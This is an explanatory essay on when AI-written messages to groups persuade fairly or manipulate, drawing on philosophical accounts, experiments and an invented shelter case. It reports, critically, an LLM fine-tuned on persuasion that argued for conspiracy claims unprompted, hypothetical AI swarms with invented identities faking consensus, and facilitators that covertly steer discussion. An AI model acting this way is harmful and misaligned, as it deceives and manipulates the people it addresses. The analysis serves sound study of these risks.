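# Persuasion and Manipulation in AI-Written Messages to Groups

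## What AI-written messages to groups are, and the terms needed to judge them

An AI-written message to a group is a text, drafted by a large language model (LLM), that reaches many people and is meant to change what they think or do. An LLM is an AI system that is trained on text and can write messages and hold conversations. The message may be a health notice, a charity appeal, a campaign text or a plea for calm between neighbours. Officials, fundraisers and campaigners wrote such messages long before LLMs existed, but one person can now use an LLM to produce hundreds of versions, or answer every reply, in an afternoon.

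AI-written messages to groups are already ordinary. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) put the share of United Nations press releases with AI-assisted writing at 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024, a figure now two years old. The MJ reported in *AI use increases but barriers remain* that, among councils that answered a Local Government Association survey, the share using no AI fell from 19% to 11% in a year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe much of AI-generated content's influence on people as benign or even beneficial, but add that such content can also change beliefs without people's full awareness or consent.

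### Four forms of message

The simplest form is one text sent to everyone. UK government press officers can draft such texts with Assist, an LLM-based tool. Communicators in hundreds of departments and organisations use it daily, according to Government Communications' *Supporting communicators with generative AI*. About 6,500 people had access in October 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Assist*, the public record of the tool. The record also lists official guidance on behaviour change among the documents the tool can draw on, so a draft may contain persuasive techniques the writer didn't ask for. A flood warning drafted this way reaches every household in the same words, and any reader can compare it with a neighbour's copy.

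That check disappears when the sender tailors versions to subgroups. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had an LLM and human writers compose short social media appeals for six cancer charities. They sorted American participants into 24 audiences by age band, gender, political leaning and religiosity. The instructions for a tailored post were to fit tone, language and message to one audience, such as young, religious, left-wing women, to use emotive language freely, and to avoid false claims. A charity that used such posts would ask everyone for the same donation but give an older conservative man and a young left-leaning woman different reasons to donate, and neither would know what the other had read.

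A chatbot that talks to many members separately goes further, because it can adjust to each answer. In the American midterm campaigns of 2026, some candidates used chatbots to text voters, including Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who called himself "personally pretty against AI". CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns give the chatbot approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The chatbot can then hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each voter cares about. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), one firm, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held some 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July. About 5–10% of recipients reply, and 10–20% of those continue for ten texts or more. A human almost always writes the opening text, and the AI takes over when someone replies. Campaigns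 then use what voters have told the chatbot to shape later messages, so the conversation also serves as a survey, though voters may not realize it.

In the fourth form, the AI takes part in the group's discussion, and it may do so openly. For example, a tenants' association could add a labelled assistant to its online forum and ask it to list the points both sides of a dispute accept, then draft a statement for members to amend. An AI facilitator is an LLM that openly guides a group's discussion or drafts its shared statements.

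It may also take part under an invented identity. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes sets of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared objective while varying their tone, adapt to the replies they get, and need little human oversight. Such agents could join a community and shift its conversation over a long period. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes fabricated consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree, as a greater danger than the volume of false content. Both works describe what such swarms could do rather than documenting an actual one. The second also argues that mixed teams of humans and AI are more likely than fully autonomous operations, since an effective campaign still depends on local networks.

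### Who is doing the influencing

An LLM drafts the message, but a reader may have to look in three places to find out who is trying to influence them.

One is the person who sets the goal. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, used ChatGPT to write laws, policies and communications for a city of about 20,000 people. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) drew on 1,974 of his chat sessions, which he released after a public records request. In one, he asked for help rewording an email so it would not sound as if the city had broken the law. The aim was entirely his, but a resident who opens such an email sees only the wording. The Cabinet Office's rules for Assist likewise hold the official who uses a draft responsible for it.

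The organisation that sends the message is another, and it may not be the only organisation with a stake. In July 2026 Ashley Smith, a mother of four in Knoxville, Tennessee, received a text from a nonprofit called Neighbors for Strong Communities. The nonprofit asked her to speak up for licence-plate cameras made by the company Flock, and offered to have AI draft her email to public officials. She noticed that the draft appeared only if she said she supported the cameras. Sledge (2026), in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, traced the campaign to a partnership between the nonprofit and Flock. The text had revealed little about this partnership. On its website, the nonprofit acknowledged Flock's part but insisted that it had designed and run the campaign independently. The county commission voted to cancel the Flock contract despite the campaign.

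A model may also try to persuade people without being told to. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Persuasion*. They further trained a small open model on persuasive arguments about harmless topics, after removing every deceptive argument. They then gave it simulated users who doubted some claim, with no instruction to persuade. The training raised the share of first replies that argued for the claim from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from zero to 4% on plainly harmful claims, but hardly changed it on controversial ones. These were attempts by one small model on simulated users, and they do not show that anybody would have been convinced. Still, a charity or council that buys a model tuned to write persuasive copy has some reason to check what else the tuning did. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, in which developers optimise a product to hold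 users' attention and it ends up reinforcing harmful beliefs that nobody set out to spread.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Writers on the subject do not use "persuasion" in one sense. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves it for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and sets manipulation apart as a different thing. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use the broader sense. This is the more convenient one, because it allows us to call a message persuasive before deciding whether it is fair. In what follows, then:

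- **Persuasion** is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication. The audience can, at least in theory, resist it.
- **Rational persuasion** works by true and relevant reasons that the audience can inspect and reject. It succeeds only if the reasons survive scrutiny.
- **Manipulation** is influence that gets round or impairs a person's ability to reason about a choice, for instance by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting the facts. This is a working definition, and philosophers dispute it.
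- **Deception** is deliberately causing a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation.
- **Coercion** forces a choice by removing the alternatives or attaching a threat to them, as when a landlord tells tenants to sign a petition or lose their homes.
- **Nudging** changes how a choice is laid out and leaves every option open. A form with "I will attend the meeting" already ticked is a nudge.

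El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that someone can manipulate a person without giving them any false belief, by playing on their emotions to get them to act. They also count relevant feelings as a proper part of sound reasoning, so an emotional message is not necessarily manipulative. A charity that describes a sick child, for example, is telling donors something that matters to their decision.

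*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, with the influencer's intentions hidden from the target. Covert steering means pushing an audience towards a view while hiding the aim, the sender or the method. The Knoxville text comes close to this, whether or not the cameras are a good idea.

Real messages mix the categories. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames a client about their body in the same session. Researchers therefore often examine the parts of a message separately and count manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics such as an appeal to guilt or a false deadline.

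### How researchers measure an effect

Whether a message is manipulative and whether it works are separate questions, and the second needs an experiment. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to receive a message or to join a control group that does not. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference. Simon describes one such comparison in the UK, in which more than 42,000 people discussed political topics with LLMs. Their attitudes afterwards differed from the control group's by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

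The measured effect of a persuasive message can depend on what the control group did. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in three countries, some people discussed a topic with an LLM that argued for one side, while the control group read information cards that were also one-sided. The difference between the groups therefore shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading material. A comparison with people who had read nothing might well have given a different figure.

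Results come in two main units. The first is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely values spread around their average. In the first of Caffier and colleagues' two experiments, participants had an average age of 45 with an SD of nearly 16 years. Where values follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one SD of the average, which here would mean ages from 29 to 61. An effect size in SD divides the difference between two groups' averages by that spread:

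effect size = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ SD

Suppose people rate a plan from 0 to 100, their ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 25, and those who read a message average 5 points higher than the control group. The effect is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 SD. Researchers use this unit to compare studies that used different scales. But in a like-minded audience whose ratings have an SD of 10, the same 5-point difference would count as 0.5 SD.

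A percentage-point change is the difference between two percentages. If support for a plan rises from 40% to 46%, it has risen by 6 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 15%. Some studies, including several in Bengio and colleagues' comparison, also use the term for movement along a 0–100 scale of agreement. On such a scale, average agreement may shift by 10 points because everyone moved a little, even if no one crossed the middle, so the shift does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

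Trials on divided groups also need to distinguish issue polarisation, the distance between groups in their opinions on a question, from affective polarisation, which is dislike and distrust of people in the opposing group. Either can occur without the other. Neighbours may disagree completely about a bypass and still look after each other's children, while rival football supporters may loathe one another even if they agree on every point of policy.

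### The shelter case

An invented case illustrates how these terms relate. A city council plans a homeless shelter, and two districts with 20,000 residents in total are quarrelling over it. The council asks an LLM to help calm the quarrel. "Calm" could mean that residents stop treating each other as enemies or that they stop objecting to the shelter, and a message might achieve either without the other. The council has three drafts.

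**Message A** names the council as its sender. It states the shelter's true costs and benefits and the reasons people on both sides have offered. Everyone receives the same text.

**Message B** comes in two versions, one for each district. Every sentence in both is true, but each version leaves out whatever its district would dislike.

**Message C** appears as posts by local residents who say that most neighbours already agree. The residents do not exist.

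Message A is rational persuasion, or close to it. Message C is deception, because it tries to make people believe in neighbours and an agreement that the council has made up. Deception like this is plausible. Planning Magazine reported that an AI platform may have helped generate 20,000 emails to an air-quality regulator in Southern California, whose board then voted 7–5 against a rule phasing out gas appliances.

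Message B is the difficult one to judge. Both versions would pass a fact-check, and the council could defend each omission as ordinary editing for a busy reader. But a resident who compared her version with the one sent to the other district would probably feel manipulated. Whether she would be right depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

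## Choosing a test for when influence becomes manipulation

A resident who compares the two versions of Message B could complain that the council hid what it was doing, bypassed her judgement, or gave her a one-sided picture. She could also complain that it wanted to persuade her without caring whether its reasons were good, or that it led her to a view she would drop if she knew everything. Philosophers have built an account of manipulation on each of these complaints. The accounts mostly agree about clear cases but disagree about cases like hers.

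### What the audience cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, or more fully as "intentionally and covertly influencing" people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was influencing them.

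Someone who wants a partner to clean the house might falsely say that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner makes a sensible decision based on a false belief, and feels played after finding out. People who face an argument or a threat do not feel played, because they can see what the other person is doing. Influence can also be hidden without a lie. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, unlike a nutrition label, because the placement is meant to work outside diners' awareness.

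However, a lot of manipulation isn't hidden. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, where both the aim and the method are obvious. Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) describes the "roach motel", a service so tiring to cancel that customers stay, often knowing exactly why.

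Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a covert one. In their view, someone who keeps making such attempts may deserve to be called manipulative, but has not manipulated a person who saw through them, because that person can allow for the influence when deciding. This may be true of many guilt trips, but it does not fit the teenager, who never tried to hide anything, or the cancellation page, which wears down even customers who understand it.

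Anyone who applies the account to AI-written messages also has to decide what must be hidden: the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the way the sender produced the text. Klenk points out that the last reading would make any undeclared AI-generated influence manipulative, including a council's reminder to put the bins out. He also worries, on moral grounds, that if manipulation is hidden by definition, the obvious remedy is to train people to spot it, which puts the burden on victims rather than manipulators.

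### What happens to the audience's reasoning

Another view is that manipulation bypasses reason, so that people act without weighing anything. The usual example is a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without noticing that they were urged to. Such advertisements almost certainly don't work as well as people imagine, but if they did work that well, everyone would call them manipulative.

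It is hard to decide how literally to take "bypass". A strict reading covers subliminal messages and hypnosis but hardly anything a council or charity would send, since people who give in to guilt or peer pressure have usually thought about it. A loose reading, which counts any influence that isn't a rational argument, covers far too much. It would include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and smart clothes at a job interview, both examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Klenk adds that it would also include testimony, since people accept much of what a credible source tells them without deliberating, and nobody thinks the source has manipulated them.

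One repair is to count feelings as part of reason, but we still have to decide which appeals to feeling are fair, which is close to the original question. A more promising repair drops the word "bypass". The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's reasoning, interfering with it so that people fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. The words "or impairs" in the working definition of manipulation allow for such cases. But people have moral reasons, selfish reasons and reasons they are unaware of, and critics ask which of these count.

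Noggle's own account is more specific about the damage manipulation does. In a 1996 paper he argued that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it is on something that matters little to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago fits the account well, because he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. On this view, deception is one kind of manipulation, but a message can also be manipulative when every sentence in it is true.

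Pure pressure is the hard case for Noggle, because a friend who threatens to sulk may leave you with an accurate idea of what will happen if you refuse. Noggle replied in 2025 that such pressure works when people give in against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. A worn-out parent who buys the phone fits this explanation. But someone who calmly decides that a week of sulking isn't worth it does not seem to have made a mistake. In his encyclopedia entry, Noggle leaves open whether the reply will convince people.

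Philosophers who take this approach also disagree about whose standards determine whether a state of mind is faulty. Suppose an official sincerely believes a wrong crime figure and puts it in a letter. If manipulation means trying to cause a state of mind that the sender regards as faulty, the official has only made an error. But if the facts set the standard, the official could still be manipulating readers despite being sincere.

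### How the sender chose the method

Klenk counts influence as manipulative when the sender aims to be effective but does not choose the method in order to show people reasons. He first called this carelessness but now prefers "indifference", since a manipulator may plan with great care and be careless only about whether the audience's reasons are good ones. On this view, an official who believes every word of a message may still be manipulative if he picked the wording only because it works. In A/B testing, a website's owner shows different versions of a page to different visitors and keeps the one that brings in the most sales. Some software installs the winner automatically. Klenk thinks the owner may have acted manipulatively even if that version contains a trick the owner never intended and perhaps never saw.

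This definition may also be too broad. Under it, wearing a good suit to a job interview might count as manipulation, because the candidate wears it for effect and it tells the interviewers little about what the candidate is usually like. Klenk himself sees a risk that all generative AI would count as manipulative, in which case the account could not separate fair uses from unfair ones.

His tentative remedy is to compare the actual message with what it would have looked like if its aim had been to show this audience the reasons in this situation. A gap between the two is a sign of indifference. A council could easily try this by asking an LLM for a second draft that sets out only what bears on the decision. The result would be only a clue, partly because Klenk has yet to specify fully what revealing reasons involves.

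### Where the audience ends up

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines a statement as manipulative if it tends to move people's behaviour further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", and as deceptive if it does the same to their beliefs. Neither definition depends on the sender's state of mind. People are in semi-ideal conditions when they have all the publicly available information relevant to the question in front of them and enough time to think about it, even if they reason poorly. Tarsney deliberately keeps these conditions modest so that researchers could put real people in something close to them and see what those people conclude.

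Suppose a resident thinks there is a 40% chance that the shelter will reduce rough sleeping, but would say 60% after reading everything and thinking it over. A message that raises her estimate to 70% isn't deceptive under this definition, because it leaves her 10 points from her considered view instead of 20. A message that raises it to 90% is deceptive even though it moved her in the right direction, because she ends up 30 points away. Distance can't be measured this way between choices, so for them Tarsney asks only whether the message led her to an option that she would, on informed reflection, rank below the one she would otherwise have chosen.

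Tarsney means this as a stricter standard for AI than people apply to one another. A car maker may advertise its safety award and not mention a rival's award from a more credible organisation. Buyers tolerate this because they expect it, and because humans are fairly evenly matched at misleading each other. Neither reason safely applies to AI. A model can tailor selective truths to millions of individual people and may become better at it than any copywriter. People may also trust it blindly, as Tarsney trusts his navigation app, which could easily send him past a particular restaurant.

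The invented neighbours in Message C are a problem for this kind of test. Suppose their posts persuade a resident to support the shelter, but she would have supported it anyway after reading everything. Under the test, the posts did not manipulate her with respect to that choice, because they did not lead her away from the one she would endorse. The test can also count an honest mistake as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse.

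Tarsney accepts the emphasis on results, arguing that a model that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. His definitions also apply one question at a time, so the posts remain deceptive about what the neighbours think. Even so, the standard is much stricter about the views people end up with than about how they reach them. He estimates that testing a single model against it directly would take thousands of hours of human work. Because each person has her own considered view, one message to a large group can also manipulate some members and not others.

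### When nobody intended it

An LLM can write a guilt trip that nobody asked for, and the accounts differ on whether that counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues require an intention to influence covertly, and Noggle's 1996 account requires an attempt to make someone's state of mind fall short of an ideal. The simple view that manipulation bypasses reason requires no intention, because it describes only what happens in the audience, but Renzo's version does require one. Klenk requires a goal, but a thing's function can count as one, so a "watch next video" button that exists to keep people watching has a goal. Tarsney requires neither an intention nor a goal.

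Most philosophers have assumed that manipulators must at least be able to form intentions. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) repeats Marcia Baron's example of someone apologising for having manipulated a friend without meaning to or realising it, which sounds odd. But the intention required may be slight. Baron requires only the aim of getting people to do what one wants and recklessness about how one does it.

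If no one can identify an intention in a model, one could conclude that no manipulation took place, which would benefit whoever runs the model. Some philosophers say that the technology manipulates only in a looser sense, and others look for a failure of care by its designers. Baron's idea of recklessness is probably the most useful for people who approve messages. Tarsney describes a campaign whose LLM sends voters individual texts, some of which are misleading without anyone on the staff knowing. The staff had an aim but left the method to chance. Their good faith may reduce the blame they deserve, but it does not show that the voters were treated fairly.

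### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Two teams led by Google DeepMind researchers distinguish manipulation's effect on people's thinking from its later consequences. El-Sayed and colleagues call damage to someone's reasoning or autonomy a process harm, and any harm that results from the persuasion an outcome harm. Fair persuasion can still lead to an outcome harm. For example, someone might give a parent excellent arguments for cooking a nutritious meal, and the child might turn out to be allergic to it. Manipulation does process harm even when everything turns out well.

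El-Sayed and colleagues do not count sound arguments as rational persuasion if the audience cannot follow the language or the technical terms. For example, a council that answers worried residents with forty pages of planning jargon has not reasoned with them, even if every page is correct.

Outcomes are hard to judge in advance. Advice to count calories may help one reader and harm another who is already underweight. Akbulut and colleagues add that before a model's release, developers can reliably observe what it writes but not how it will affect readers. They therefore want pre-release tests to use a definition that covers the process as well as the outcome. They describe the EU's AI Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. In their experiments, they used the number of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, and changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome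 harm. They acknowledge that the second proxy is limited because people also change their minds when a model persuades them fairly.

Not everyone accepts that the process harms autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so any claim that autonomy was lost needs experimental evidence. The philosopher Sarah Buss makes the related point that manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choices. Neither objection justifies misleading people, but both are reasons to describe process harm as damage to people's reasoning, which is easier to show than a loss of autonomy.

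### Whether a good aim excuses the method

A message from officials who want to calm a quarrel can still be manipulative, because none of the five accounts makes an exception for good aims. Klenk (2025) observes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that influence meant to improve people's health or learning may still use manipulative means.

Whether the message is wrong all things considered is a separate question, and here the aim does matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, which few people would condemn. Many philosophers explain this by calling manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning a real wrong that other considerations can outweigh. Because the wrong still counts, the interrogator should have asked a straightforward question if that would have worked. Others think there is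 only a presumption that manipulation is wrong, and that this presumption can fail completely, as it does when a footballer feints or a play moves its audience to tears. Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since people use mild forms of it all the time to get past awkwardness and put each other at ease.

According to the encyclopedia, the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not justify every kind of influence. The unavoidability of influence is a popular defence because of cases like a surgeon's, who has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first and may as well choose the order that helps the patient decide well. But passengers on a crowded underground train are also bound to bump into each other, and this does not entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

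Tarsney's argument against well-meant AI deception seems especially strong for divided groups. To tell kind deception from malign deception, someone has to judge what people ought to believe and what is good for them. There is usually no need to deceive people who agree about that, and when they disagree, the system ends up promoting the values of whoever built or regulates it. In a town quarrelling over a shelter, a council that deceived residents for their own good would be taking a side while claiming to keep the peace.

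A good aim can excuse a manipulative message only if the harm the message prevents is serious and no fair message would prevent it. A public body with three weeks to write a letter can rarely meet both conditions, though an interrogator with only an hour might.

### Fear, guilt and other feelings

A flood warning ought to frighten people whose homes are about to flood, because fear draws their attention to a real danger and gives them a reason to leave. Noggle's standard for emotions, that the feeling should suit the situation, is helpful here. Fear suits the situation when the danger is real, the message doesn't exaggerate it, and it bears on the decision. The same warning sent to a village on a hill to raise attendance at a public meeting would fail this standard, because it would exaggerate the danger, and the danger would have no bearing on whether to attend.

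The standard also applies to calm. If residents have good reason to worry about how a shelter will be staffed at night, a message that soothes them without addressing the worry leaves them calmer than the facts justify. People writing to reduce tension may overlook this because reassurance seems kinder than alarm.

Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulation if they are about to do something seriously wrong. Making them feel guilt out of proportion to the act can be manipulative. One rule that is easy to apply, drawn from the political theorist Keith Dowding, is that persuaders should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share.

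Wording alone often doesn't show whether a message is manipulative. Klenk notes that "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint, and he doubts that emotional words reliably indicate manipulation. A reviewer who deletes every emotive sentence from a draft may remove fair ones and miss a misleading omission.

### Five questions for a draft

No account of manipulation covers every case, and some philosophers doubt that any definition could. Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes, identifying the feature of a message that prompts the charge of manipulation, and asking whether that feature is a problem, matters more than agreeing on a definition. The questions below follow her advice. The early ones can be answered from the text and the facts alone, while the later ones also depend on how the sender wrote the message and who will read it.

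1. Is every claim true in the sense in which readers will take it? A politician who says that "some people" may pay more tax, when everyone will, has misled people without saying anything false.
2. Does the message leave out anything that could change a reader's mind? Every message leaves something out, so ask why. The omitted point may have mattered little, or the sender may have expected readers to dislike it.
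3. Is the sender hiding the aim, the sender's identity or the method? Something that a reader could easily find out is not hidden.
4. Does the message exploit a weakness instead of giving a reason? False urgency does, and so does the fear of being the odd one out. Many such tactics stop working once readers notice them, but pressure may not.
5. Would the audience object on learning how the sender wrote the message and chose who would get it?

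A false or misleading claim is enough to send a draft back. A bad answer to one of the next three questions shows the writer what to change. The fifth question is a check on the others. It has to be about the method rather than the policy, because people who oppose a shelter will object to any message in favour of it. A lack of objections does not prove that a method is fair, either. Klenk imagines an AI system that gradually changes its users' idea of what counts as manipulation until they no longer object to it.

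### The verdicts on messages A, B and C

The council's drafts were an open statement sent to everyone (A), two true but selective versions (B) and posts attributed to invented residents (C). The table shows whether each draft is manipulative on each account.

| Account | Message A | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, unless residents can easily find the other version | Yes |
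| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | No | No, because residents weigh true claims | Only as far as it works by a pull to conform |
| Faulty state of mind | No | Yes, if the council means to leave a lopsided picture | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | No | Yes, because expected dislike decided what to omit | Yes |
| Leading people away from the choice they would endorse | No, unless an error misleads them | Yes for residents whom the full facts would have led to choose differently | Depends on the resident, though it always deceives them about their neighbours |

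The strict version of bypassing reason gives an uncertain answer even on Message C, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone. On Message B, the other four accounts each depend on a different fact: what residents can find out, what the council intended, how it chose its omissions, and what residents would think if they had read everything. The council can say how it chose its omissions without a survey. It left points out because a district would dislike them, which is damaging.

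Each version leaves out whatever would have bothered its own readers, so the council could not credibly reply that it was only being brief. If it had cut for length, it would have cut the same minor points from both. As described, Message B fails the question about omission and probably the one about hidden method, so the resident who feels manipulated is right.

The council could keep its two versions if it made them fair. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation itself, and they count giving people the reasons that bear on their own lives as part of rational persuasion. But they list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of concern. The district next to the site could read first about night staffing, and the other district first about cost, as long as both get all the main facts and a link to the other version.

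Whether Message B would also be wrong all things considered depends on what else the council could do. If a crowd were about to attack the building and only a selective message would stop it, sending one might be justified, though still manipulative. In an ordinary planning dispute, the council can send Message A instead, so it has no such excuse for Message B, and Message C is even harder to justify.

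## Applying the test when the aim is agreement within a group

Suppose the council publishes Message A, its open statement of the shelter's costs and benefits, and the two districts keep quarrelling. The council might then set up an online discussion in which an AI facilitator helps residents look for a position they can share. The five questions for a draft apply to everything the facilitator writes. But they cover a message's effect on each reader separately, and the members of a group also react to each other.

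### What a group adds

Members of a group may differ on whether they would object to the method, and an average of their answers is a poor guide. If a facilitator's summary for twenty residents drops a point about night staffing that two of them raised, the other eighteen may be content, but those two are better placed to say whether the summary was fair.

People also work out what is normal or decent by watching each other. A resident who isn't sure whether a reasonable person could oppose a shelter will look at what the neighbours write. A slanted summary can do more damage in a group than in a private chat, because each reader knows that everyone else has seen it and may take the others' silence for agreement.

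Agreement is also evidence when people reach it independently. If twenty people think about a question separately and reach the same answer, they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake, which is some reason to believe the answer. Their agreement gives no such reason if they copied one another or all got their opinions from a single source.

The invented residents in Message C fake this evidence crudely, but a group of real people can also appear to agree more than it does. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents interview their users and then deliberate for them, often while the users are away. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes averaged 0.745 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1. Opinions that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, although there were only 33 of those. In one discussion,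 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. The agents represented real users, but some of the agreement probably came from the language models.

### When calm serves the stronger party

Suppose tenants have had no heating since November and have started sending the landlord angry messages in the building's group chat. An AI facilitator thanks everyone for their honesty, notes that both sides want a pleasant building and suggests a fresh start. The chat becomes friendlier. The landlord gains and the tenants lose, because the boiler is still broken and their anger was the only pressure they had.

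The facilitator can favour the landlord just by treating the complaint and the landlord's reply as equally valid perspectives, because the landlord gets what they want if nothing happens. This works even if no sentence is false or favours the landlord on its own. The tenants' anger suited their situation by Noggle's standard for emotions, but the facilitator soothed it without getting the boiler mended.

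Calming people can still help those with a grievance. Few landlords will read dozens of angry posts, and in a city close to rioting, people may get hurt before anyone has established who was right. But this justifies calming people only alongside an answer to their complaint, or at least a date for one.

British officials provide a human-run precedent. In *'Controlled spontaneity'*, a May 2019 Middle East Eye investigation, Cobain reported that the government planned campaigns before terrorist attacks and designed them to look like spontaneous public responses. Planners tested hashtags and printed "impromptu" posters in advance. After the London Bridge attack of June 2017, men from an unmarked van put up posters behind the police cordon. An official rang the local council to say, "We're sending you a hundred imams," and about a hundred imams and Muslim community leaders came. One organiser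 of an event where Muslims gave out thousands of roses told Cobain that it was a grassroots initiative without government help, but did not mention that she worked in law enforcement at the Home Office.

The aim was to prevent violence, and one planner said many of the public's responses really were spontaneous. But officials were still covertly steering the public. People who saw the posters had reason to think they were seeing how other Londoners felt, when some of it was how officials wanted them to feel.

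Some planners worried about what the campaigns displaced. One called them "an anaesthetic for the wider community" and no replacement for looking after the people worst affected. Another complained that they crowded out a difficult debate about the causes of terrorism. In Salisbury, where Russian agents had used the nerve agent Novichok in 2018, the local team rejected some central government suggestions. Residents had told the team they didn't want "I heart Salisbury" T-shirts and just wanted the Novichok cleared up. Cobain relied heavily on unnamed planners but also saw internal documents. The Cabinet Office told him that some of its emergency planning was public and some was for internal use, but did not comment on the criticisms.

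Staged unity may also make people doubt genuine unity. In June 2026, after a night of unrest in Belfast, the family of a badly injured man appealed for calm through the police, and many people on social media decided that the state had dictated the statement. Adler (2026), a former counter-terrorism detective judging from experience without direct evidence about this family, thought the police had almost certainly helped polish the wording, which he called standard practice. He allowed that the family may have meant it, in which case people were doubting a sincere appeal.

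### Whether a mediator can avoid shaping a discussion

Defenders of AI facilitators can fairly say that no mediator is neutral, because someone has to decide who speaks first, what the question is and when the discussion ends. Mediators also disagree about their purpose. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, point out that some traditions aim to empower people and help them recognise each other, while others retell the story of the conflict or manage a process built around each side's interests. If every mediator shapes the discussion, accusing one of steering it may seem pointless.

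Some influence on a group discussion is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every kind of influence. Some kinds are easy to accept. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, a study in six middle-income countries, used an AI-assisted platform that ran the speaking queue, nudged people who had not volunteered to talk, stepped in when someone was uncivil, and took groups through the pros and cons of each proposal. These rules affect a discussion, but even someone who opposed every proposal could agree to all of them.

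Help with wording can be just as open. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested changes to their messages. The person could accept, modify or ignore the suggestions. The other person had a better opinion of the conversation as a result, and the participants' policy positions did not change.

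Shaping is acceptable if members know what the facilitator is trying to achieve, if they can refuse its suggestions without losing anything, and if it would behave the same way if the group's opinions were reversed. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A facilitator that asks an opponent of the shelter for reasons should ask a supporter too. One told to "help residents come to terms with the shelter" fails the test however politely it writes, because it would have to resist the group if residents found a good argument against the plan.

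Treating everyone in the group equally is still not enough. The two districts might agree to halve the number of beds without giving any say to the people who would have slept in them. An organiser therefore has to justify who is in the group as well as how the facilitator behaves.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts and revises a statement

The best-known AI facilitator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Members of the group never talk to each other. Each deals privately with the system, which looks for a statement they can all endorse. One question takes about 15 minutes:

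1. Each member, usually one of five, has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. An LLM combines the opinions into many candidate statements with different wordings and compromises.
3. Another LLM uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select statements for the group to see.
5. Members rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
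6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system uses the criticisms, the original opinions and the winning text to draft revised statements, and members rank these too.
7. Members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The system thus holds a simulated election before the real one. Its voting rule ignores how strongly people say they feel, which removes one incentive to exaggerate, and it keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. One such rule, the Schulze method, compares candidates in pairs, and a candidate that beats each of the others wins. If the results form a cycle, with P beating Q, Q beating R and R beating P, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories.

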